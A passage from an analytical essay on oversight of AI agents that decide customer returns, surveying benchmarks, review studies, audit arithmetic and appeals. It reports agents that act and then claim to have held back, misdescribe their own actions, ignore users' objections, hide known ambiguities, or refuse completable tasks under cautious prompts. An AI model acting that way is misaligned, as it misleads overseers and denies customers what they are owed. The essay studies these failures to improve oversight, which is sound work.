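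The business has to write this list itself, because agents don't seem to take more care when an action changes something. Liu and colleagues found that models stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks where they should have held back from an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report. The longer the list is, the more often staff and customers will have to wait for approval.

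A delay takes less staff time than approval, since a human has to step in only when something has gone wrong. But the business pays to store things it no longer wants, and customers may wait longer for their money. A delay also protects only people who notice the mistake in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its service stopped working, but a wrong refusal causes no such visible failure. The shop could keep returned boots for 30 days before posting them back, but this would help only if it told the customer how to reach a clerk.

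It would be risky to rely on the agent to notify the person affected. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel a flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when the search mentioned two reservations in that name but showed only one. In one version, they told 13 agents that the action could be undone and gave them a tool for undoing it. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that went ahead, 11 told the user about the second reservation, or the equivalent problem, in at most half of the runs where they acted. A delay should therefore come with an automatic notice to the person affected.

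### Settling a known ambiguity in advance

The limits above reduce the harm from a misreading, but defining "unused" can prevent the misreading itself. Agents in the DRIP-R tests followed the returns policy better after the researchers clarified it.

An ambiguous term is easy to define once somebody has noticed the ambiguity. The shop could look for unclear clauses by giving the agent the same 50 requests several times and checking which requests get different answers from one run to the next. This would miss any clause that the agent always misreads in the same way.

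A definition also makes decisions more uniform, which is a disadvantage if the definition is wrong. Suppose that, without a definition, an agent refuses 70% of refund requests for boots tried on indoors. If the shop defines "unused" as "never put on", the agent will refuse all of them, and the shop will owe compensation to more customers if a tribunal disagrees with the definition. Someone who knows consumer law should check the definition, and the shop should record when it took effect so that it can find the affected customers later.

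### When a question is worth its cost

For everything else, the shop needs a rule for escalation. The agent should ask a human when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the share of such errors that the human would catch, and *B* is the cost of asking. This is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, applied to a single decision. If the chance of error is 15%, the human catches 70% of errors and a review costs 8 euros, the rule gives these results.

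| Value of the item | Expected saving from asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 0.15 × 40 × 0.70 = 4.20 euros | Act |
| 180 euros (the boots) | 0.15 × 180 × 0.70 = 18.90 euros | Ask |
| 900 euros | 0.15 × 900 × 0.70 = 94.50 euros | Ask |

Asking becomes worthwhile at 8 / (0.15 × 0.70), or about 76 euros. A fixed value ceiling is the same rule, but it assumes the same chance of error in every case. If the agent gets only 2% of ordinary returns wrong, the right ceiling for those is about 571 euros, which would be far too high for a return that depends on an undefined word.

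The shop has to count the customer's losses as well as its own. If it counted only its own money, a wrong refusal would appear to cost nothing, and the agent would never ask before refusing.

An agent that applies the rule one case at a time also undervalues questions whose answers can be reused. A single 40-euro return doesn't justify a question that costs 8 euros. But if the clerk's answer applies to 20 such returns under the same clause, asking saves an expected 84 euros.

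The rule fails if the agent's confidence is wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance of error at 1% when it is really 15%. For the 900-euro item, it calculates that asking would save an average of 0.01 × 900 × 0.70 = 6.30 euros, so it acts alone, although asking would really save an average of 94.50 euros. Such overconfidence is most likely in cases like the boots, because an agent that has not noticed the second meaning of "unused" has no reason to report doubt.

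The shop can use its own records instead of the agent's reported confidence. If clerks have overturned 15% of the agent's refusals that involved "unused", the shop can use 15% for that word. For a clause with no history, the shop needs to make a cautious guess until it has enough decisions to go by.

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter standard that does not need a probability. An agent may act only if, for each assumption behind the request, it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. That standard makes sense for deleting a database, but for a 40-euro return it would often mean spending 8 euros to save 4.20.

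### Do agents stop when they should?

All these rules depend on an agent being able to recognise a case it shouldn't decide alone. Liu and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should have gone ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change to the other, such as removing a necessary detail or making a tool fail, meant that it should have refused or asked. A model scored only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that acted at random could expect at most 25%.

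Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 almost level at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped correctly in only 59.1% of the others. When the request left the intended action ambiguous, which is closest to the boots case, no model scored above 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3%. There were only 30 such pairs, so the ranking within that group means little.

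In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but failed to tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already seen it, so a better search would not have helped.

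A language model generated the tasks, but three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. The tested models all date from May 2026 or earlier. More capable models were not consistently better at stopping. DeepSeek's V4 Pro completed more tasks than its predecessor, V3.2, but stopped correctly less often (42.8% versus 52.1%).

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) found a similar problem in data analysis. In one part of the study, the researchers took 51 forecasting tasks and hid which column the agent was supposed to predict. One task originally asked for the number of bicycles rented each hour. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible false one called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict the "value". Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the columns counted two types of rider and predicted their sum.

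The five agents forecast the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of these tasks, roughly as often as if they had chosen by tossing a coin. They couldn't be expected to know which column was right, but they could have pointed out the problem. Gemini 3 Flash clearly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, yet it never invited the user to correct its choice in its final answers. No agent invited a correction in more than 4% of runs.

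When the agents could ask one question of a model that knew the answer, the share of wrong forecasts fell from 39% to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4. The agents were clearly able to use the answers, but real managers answer less promptly and less accurately, so a business should expect a smaller improvement.

### What prompts change

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to ask more questions. Stoisser and colleagues compared two prompts. One allowed the agent to ask a question, while the other told it to ask only if it could not solve the task otherwise and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. They tested both on the forecasting tasks and on a second set of 61 tasks that did not reveal how the answers would be scored. The table shows how often three of the agents asked when the task was unclear and when it was clear.

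| Agent | Missing information | Question allowed: unclear / clear | Questions discouraged: unclear / clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | What to predict | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | How scoring works | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | What to predict | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | How scoring works | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | What to predict | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% |
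| Claude Haiku 4.5 | How scoring works | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that prompts change how often agents ask more than whether they ask at the right time. The results of the scoring tasks support this well. GPT-5.4 asked almost every time under the permissive prompt and never under the stricter one, and neither was useful. If a returns agent behaved the same way on 10,000 returns, of which 500 were unclear, it would ask about 8,265 needless questions under the permissive prompt, which would cost 66,120 euros at 8 euros each. Under the stricter prompt, it would decide all 500 unclear returns alone.

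The conclusion is too strong for the tasks that hid what to predict. On those tasks, discouraging agents from asking questions improved the timing of every agent except GPT-5.4, because the agents that improved dropped most of their needless questions and kept many of the useful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did fairly well on both sets of tasks. One plausible reason for the difference is that two candidate columns are easy to see in the data, but nothing draws attention to a missing scoring rule.

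Liu and colleagues also tried prompts on three models. In their strongest prompt, they told the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and possible, and to refuse or ask if it was not.

| Model | Prompt | Completed correctly | Stopped correctly | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
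| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Original | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

To separate timing from frequency, they used a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is how often the model stops when it should, *F* is how often it stops when it shouldn't, and *z* converts each percentage into a position on a normal curve. A model that stops equally often in both situations has a *d′* of zero, however cautious it is. The strong prompt raised *d′* from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so both became better at distinguishing when to stop. Claude Opus 4.7's *d′* barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. That model mostly became more cautious, and it wrongly stopped in 40.7% of the tasks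 it should have completed, up from 18.8%.

The improvement may be smaller in a real business, because the researchers wrote the strong prompt knowing what kinds of problem their test contained. A shop that adds such a prompt should test it on clear returns as well as unclear ones. Otherwise, the shop could mistake an agent that asks about everything for one that recognises ambiguity.

### What the agent can see

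Zhao and colleagues changed what the agent's tools showed it and left its instructions the same. They ran 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models available in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 astra and GPT-6.1 sol) on 16 kinds of request like the one about Sophia Silva. In the runs below, two records always matched the description, so the agent should always have asked before acting.

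| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One record and a note that others might match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are a big improvement. When the search count included a second record, they always looked it up and never acted without asking. But when nothing indicated a second record, they almost always went ahead.

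No prompt can fix that last problem. Suppose the agent finds the same information whether one reservation matches or two. Its behaviour can depend only on what it sees, so it will act without asking equally often in both situations. A more cautious prompt will therefore also make it ask more often when only one reservation matches. In the experiment, telling agents to do only what the user had authorised had roughly this effect.

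The argument also applies to the boots. The policy's wording is the same whether the shop meant "unused" strictly or generously, so the agent can't tell which was meant by reading it more carefully. At best, it can notice that the word has two meanings, and then somebody at the shop has to choose between them.

A user's false claim can make an agent more or less likely to act when it shouldn't. When users asked earlier agents to delete a folder that the search showed had one item in it, the agents deleted it in 67% of runs. When users also said the folder was empty, the agents deleted it in 28%, so the claim seems to have prompted them to check. But when users claimed that there was only one matching reservation, although the search showed two, agents acted in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without the claim. These averages come from agents that usually acted when nothing was wrong. A returns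 agent might similarly check a customer's claim about the boots being returned but accept a claim about another order.

Better tools can prevent some of these errors even when the agent doesn't notice a problem. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search withhold both accounts until the customer gave a matching street address. This eliminated changes to the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there had been only one such customer. The simulated customers were honest and knew their own address, but a real shop would also have to stop strangers who knew a customer's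 address.

A separate program can also check each action before it takes effect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents one called ProvenanceGuard. It checks whether the agent has chosen a suitable tool, whether details such as names and amounts come from the request or the records, and whether the agent's interpretation is the only one that the context supports. On one benchmark, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of bad actions, compared with 44.3% for a language model that only judged whether an action matched the request. On a benchmark of office tasks, it still missed 18.7%, down from 32.4%, and it interrupted 13.0% of the runs that completed their task.

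The check on interpretation is the most useful one in the boots case, because it looks for a second reading even if the agent expressed no doubt. But it also relies on a language model, which could miss the same reading. If it did flag the refusal, the case would go to the returns manager, who might also read "unused" strictly.

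## Human review, audits and correction

When an agent refers a doubtful refund to a person, that person takes over the decision and may also get it wrong. In the boots case, the returns manager might notice that "unused" has a second meaning, or she might approve the refusal without giving it much thought. If she approves it, the shop can still discover the mistake through an audit or the customer's appeal, provided it has kept the right records. It then has to decide what to do about everyone else the agent refused for the same reason.

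### What a proper review costs

Companies usually answer worries about AI errors by adding a human reviewer. Mangham thinks they often wrongly assume that checking takes much less effort than doing the work. A trained person can confirm the category of an invoice in seconds, but a proper check of expert work can take nearly as much knowledge and effort as the work itself. Mangham also describes "performative" review, in which the reviewer has too little time to check anything.

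The manager can quickly check the amount of a refund against the order record. To check whether the boots count as unused, she has to read the customer's message and the policy and think about both, which is as much work as deciding the case from scratch. If a shop allows only a few seconds per case, review will therefore be a formality whenever a case depends on an unclear word.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, shows how much review can reduce the savings from AI. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to a human's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the average task takes

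4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Reviewing GPT-5's work and redoing it where needed is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI, although GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster. Newer models' work needs less redoing, but review still takes 109 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that this review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never made a mistake.

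Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 returns at 8 euros per review, that difference would cost 7,680 euros. A shop choosing an agent should therefore ask how well it identifies its own doubtful cases, as well as how often it is right.

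### How often reviewers catch mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) compared how well people handle easy checks and checks that need judgement. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The reviewers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules about which figures counted to spot.

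Each type of error appeared in very few tables, so part of the gap may come from one unusually hard table. The reviewers were online workers, not accountants. But the pattern supports the earlier suggestion that a clerk would catch fewer defensible mistakes than wrong payouts.

Reviewers also rejected fewer of the AI's answers when they had to enter the correct figure after each rejection. A shop could easily create the same problem by letting the returns manager approve a refusal with one click but requiring a written explanation to overturn it.

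People who supervise an agent for hours seem to do even worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid software testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

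An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval would have achieved almost nothing. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting a live database might be more careful. Still, a refusal that cites the shop's own policy looks normal, so a reviewer would probably find it harder to catch than the obviously dangerous commands in the test.

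Anthropic also found that ordinary users approved 97% of requests to run commands but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of small requests. Likewise, the returns manager would probably think harder about one question, such as whether boots tried on indoors should count as unused, than about 300 separate refusals. However, these rates don't measure how many errors people catch, because most commands are safe and people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

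The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but the request showed a technical command without explaining its effect. A manager who sees "Refuse 180 euros because the customer tried the boots on indoors" can disagree with the decision or the reason, neither of which appears in "Close case 4471."

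People without a technical background also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven unrequested actions. Another group set general rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since almost everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But a shop that writes "ask a manager" beside every unclear clause risks the same problem, because it only postpones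 the decision until the manager is busier.

There is less evidence from real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which the human overseer detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. The agents often found errors first by reading code and logs, so the low figures do not necessarily mean that the overseer was careless. The overseer contributed by noticing when results made no scientific sense, for instance when the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure.

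A recent failure can make reviewers more careful, but apparently not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure by the agent. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that a complaint about one refusal won't keep the returns manager alert all week.

### Automation bias

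Fatigue explains part of this, and automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, explains another part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias has led people in settings such as aviation to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its wrong advice. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave measured the effect with 1,372 people who solved reasoning problems. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than among people who had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

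PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%, when they could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus, but they paid it only to the best 10% of reviewers and gave no such feedback. Immediate feedback may matter more than money. A shop cannot provide such feedback for a defensible mistake, because nobody knows the right answer until a tribunal gives one.

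AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The table shows how many mammograms they rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
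| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples on an aircraft-identification task, and people ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

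The studies measure different things. The 7% covers all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the last column of the mammogram table covers only cases where it was wrong. The pathologists also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. The setting matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all tested experts on work like their own.

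The shop could have a clerk decide the case from the customer's message and the policy, without seeing the agent's refusal. The software would then compare the two answers. This takes as long as deciding the case without an agent, so the shop would do it only for a sample and for cases that depend on undefined words. It seems more promising than a clearer screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the agent's assumptions, and participants found errors faster and felt more confident but were not noticeably more accurate.

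Even a clerk who decides first may read "unused" strictly. Having several clerks decide independently would bring back the disagreement that is lost when a single agent decides.

### What a log must hold

If the manager does not overturn the refusal, anyone who reconsiders it later needs a record of how the agent reached it. A list of payments and messages is not enough, because the refusal was a judgement.

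| What to record | In the boots case | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The facts the agent saw | The customer's message, the order and any photographs | Telling a missing fact from a bad judgement |
| The text of the rule at the time | The returns policy with "unused" undefined | Judging the decision by the policy the customer bought under |
| The reading the agent chose | "Walking in footwear indoors counts as use" | Finding other cases with the same reading |
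| The versions of the model and its instructions | The ones in use that day | Rerunning the case |
| The action itself | No refund, boots posted back | Checking what the agent did against what it reported |
| Any human approval | Who approved it, when and what they saw | Checking whether the review was real |

The record of the action should come from the payment and shipping systems. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was describing one action and carrying out another. An agent's own summary can therefore be wrong about what it did as well as why it did it.

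The agent's reading of a clause is the hardest item to record, because it is usually available only if the agent states it. Stated reasons can be unreliable, so the shop should use the reading to find similar cases, not as proof of what caused the decision. The agent should have to name the clause and the meaning it applied, because a label such as "condition not met" would be useless. If the shop wants to test that meaning by rerunning the case with changed facts, it should do so soon after a complaint, because developers eventually retire old models.

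Yao treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. That works for the agent that booked the Davos sponsorship, since a log could show when it moved from arranging meetings to promising money. The boots case has no such moment, because the shop had authorised the agent to decide. Reviewers can still use the log there to see what information the agent had and which other customers it treated the same way.

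### Auditing by clause

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reviewing a system's overall performance works at scale but reveals harm to individuals late. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, a sample that clean would turn up only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, the upper limit after *n* clean decisions is roughly 3 / *n*.

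Now suppose that boots tried on indoors come up in 0.5% of returns and that the agent gets every one of them wrong. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none of these cases is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

A retailer with 10,000 returns could therefore refuse all 50 of these customers and still pass the audit more than a fifth of the time. The auditor's statement would be true, since an error rate of 0.5% is below 1%.

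The retailer can do better with the same 300 checks by taking 20 cases for each of 15 clauses. If the agent always misreads a clause, all 20 cases for that clause will be wrong. If it misreads the clause 10% of the time, there is a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance that none of the 20 will be wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must weight each clause's error rate by how often the clause comes up. The logs must record which clause the agent applied, or at least allow a search of customers' messages for phrases like "tried them on".

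All these calculations assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. If auditors noticed only 31% of wrong readings, as the reviewers in Beck and colleagues' experiment did with errors about the rules, 300 apparently clean decisions would put the upper bound on the true error rate at about 3.2% instead of 1%. The problem is worse for a single clause, because an auditor who reads "unused" as strictly as the agent does will pass every case. Someone who knows consumer law should audit the unclear clauses.

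A panel of AI auditors would be cheaper, but its members may share the agent's misreading. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was equivalent to about two independent votes. Human reviewers also miss many errors. The same paper reports that peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts.

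The audit should also include decisions that no software has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in an American food-aid programme. When the researchers assumed a less sensitive AI, 17 jurisdictions met the accuracy target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review. Even when they assumed the AI caught every error it was able to detect, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

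### Testing for consistency

Yan also tested how well repeated runs reveal unclear cases. An AI classifier sorted software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. It classified ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. The action labels changed between runs for five of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones.

Yan chose the tools to make this comparison, so the result does not show how often such classifiers give inconsistent answers in general. The classifier's confidence was a poor substitute for repeated runs. It fell below the threshold for human review for only 3 of 120 tools, and stayed above it for some tools whose classification was unstable. A shop could similarly rerun a few hundred closed cases each month and send any whose outcomes change to a clerk.

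The shop has to compare the agent with people who decide the same cases without seeing its answer in order to find a clause that the agent misreads the same way every time. If the agent refuses the boots in all ten runs while ten clerks split six to four, the agent's consistency is a sign that something is wrong.

### Appeals

The customer is the only person certain to look closely at the decision to refuse her return. She also knows things the log does not contain, such as that she wore the boots only on carpet. To use that knowledge, she needs a reason she can challenge, for instance that the shop counts walking indoors as use. A notice saying only that the boots "do not meet our returns conditions" does not give her one.

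Burke (2026), in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, worries that when agents make decisions at great scale and patterns of disadvantage appear, there may be no single decision to challenge and nobody obvious to hear the challenge. The boots customer does have a single decision to challenge, and the shop can name someone to hear the challenge who has the power to reverse the decision, sees the original message and is free to choose the other reading.

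The reviewer should be a person, not the agent itself or a second agent built on the same model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected incidents in which agents went wrong. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions involving less autonomous agents, the user objected and the agent carried on or went further.

Appeals correct mistakes only for the people who appeal. Suppose a shop has wrongly refused refunds to 1,000 customers who tried on 180-euro boots indoors. If 3% of them appeal and all of these succeed, the shop pays back 5,400 euros and keeps 174,600. Appeals are more valuable as a warning of a wider problem. After three successful appeals about the same word in its returns policy, the shop should audit that clause, even if no one else has complained.

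However, if a reviewer overturns 20 of 30 appealed refusals, the shop should not conclude that two-thirds of all refusals were wrong, because customers with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### Reopening old cases

Adding a definition of "unused" after the tribunal's ruling protects only later customers. The 1,000 customers the shop has already refused have claims about as good as the first customer's, since they relied on the same promise. The shop has to find them, decide their cases again and pay those it owes, without waiting for them to ask.

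Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran a small replay of this kind in another discipline. In *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, they processed 312 stored research records with both the old and new versions of the software that interpreted them. At least one field changed in 11 records. When the researchers left out saved calculation files, the new version could no longer produce six of its earlier results. Stored inputs may therefore seem unnecessary in most cases but still be essential in a few.

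Liu, He and colleagues also argue that an unchanged result may need a new approval if someone approved it under the old rule. Suppose the agent refused a customer's return because she had worn the boots and because the tags were missing, and the returns manager approved the refusal after looking only at the first reason. The missing tags might still justify the refusal, but nobody has considered whether they do, so the shop should reopen her case too.

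Good logs make rechecking past decisions much cheaper. If the agent refused 6,000 returns during the year and labelled the 1,000 that depended on wearing boots indoors, rechecking those at 8 euros each costs 8,000 euros. Without the labels, someone may have to reread all 6,000 refusals, which would cost 48,000 euros. The refunds are an additional cost in either case.

Mangham considers retraining one clerk far more precise than changing an AI system, but that depends on which part of the repair is being compared.

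| Part of the repair | A clerk who misreads "unused" | An agent that misreads "unused" |
|---|---|---|
| Later cases | Retraining changes one person's decisions, if she remembers it | One tested change can cover every later case |
| Past cases | Only her own, often with no record of her reasoning | Every case the agent handled under the clause, searchable if the shop kept logs |
| Side effects | Unlikely to change how she handles other clauses | May change the agent's answers on unrelated cases |
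| Repeat of the error | Possible if she forgets or a new clerk joins | Possible after a new model or new instructions |

The agent's backlog is usually larger than a clerk's, because a clerk who handled a tenth of the returns made only a tenth of the decisions. Mangham's concern about new problems is reasonable, but the shop can reduce the risk by keeping a set of cases with settled answers and rerunning them before it changes the instructions or the model. The boots case belongs in that set once the tribunal has decided it.

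### Reducing harm and showing care

Reopening old cases returns money to customers, and auditing by clause limits how long a misreading can spread. A log reduces harm only when somebody uses it for an audit, an appeal or a repair. Otherwise it mainly supplies evidence, as does an approval step where people approve without checking.

Companies have legal reasons to want that evidence. A&O Shearman lists record-keeping and human oversight among the practical safeguards for a company that may face an AI dispute. But a company takes a risk if it adds an approval step to look careful and then relies on it to catch mistakes. The step can even count against the company. If the log shows that the returns manager approved 400 refusals in 20 minutes, an average of three seconds each, a court would have little reason to believe that she considered what "unused" meant. Elish's work on moral crumple zones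 suggests that it would be unfair to blame her for that workload.

The shop can test its review the way Anthropic tested its software testers. Over several months, it could slip 50 wrong decisions into the manager's queue, blocked from taking effect, and count how many she rejects. If she rejects seven, the review catches 14% of such errors, and the shop should not rely on it for anything important. The planted cases need undisputed answers, so the test can't measure how she would handle a word that nobody has defined.

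Having the manager decide some returns from scratch each week would also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who seldom need to intervene in a system lose the ability to do so effectively. A manager who has not decided a return herself for a year may forget how often customers try boots on at home.
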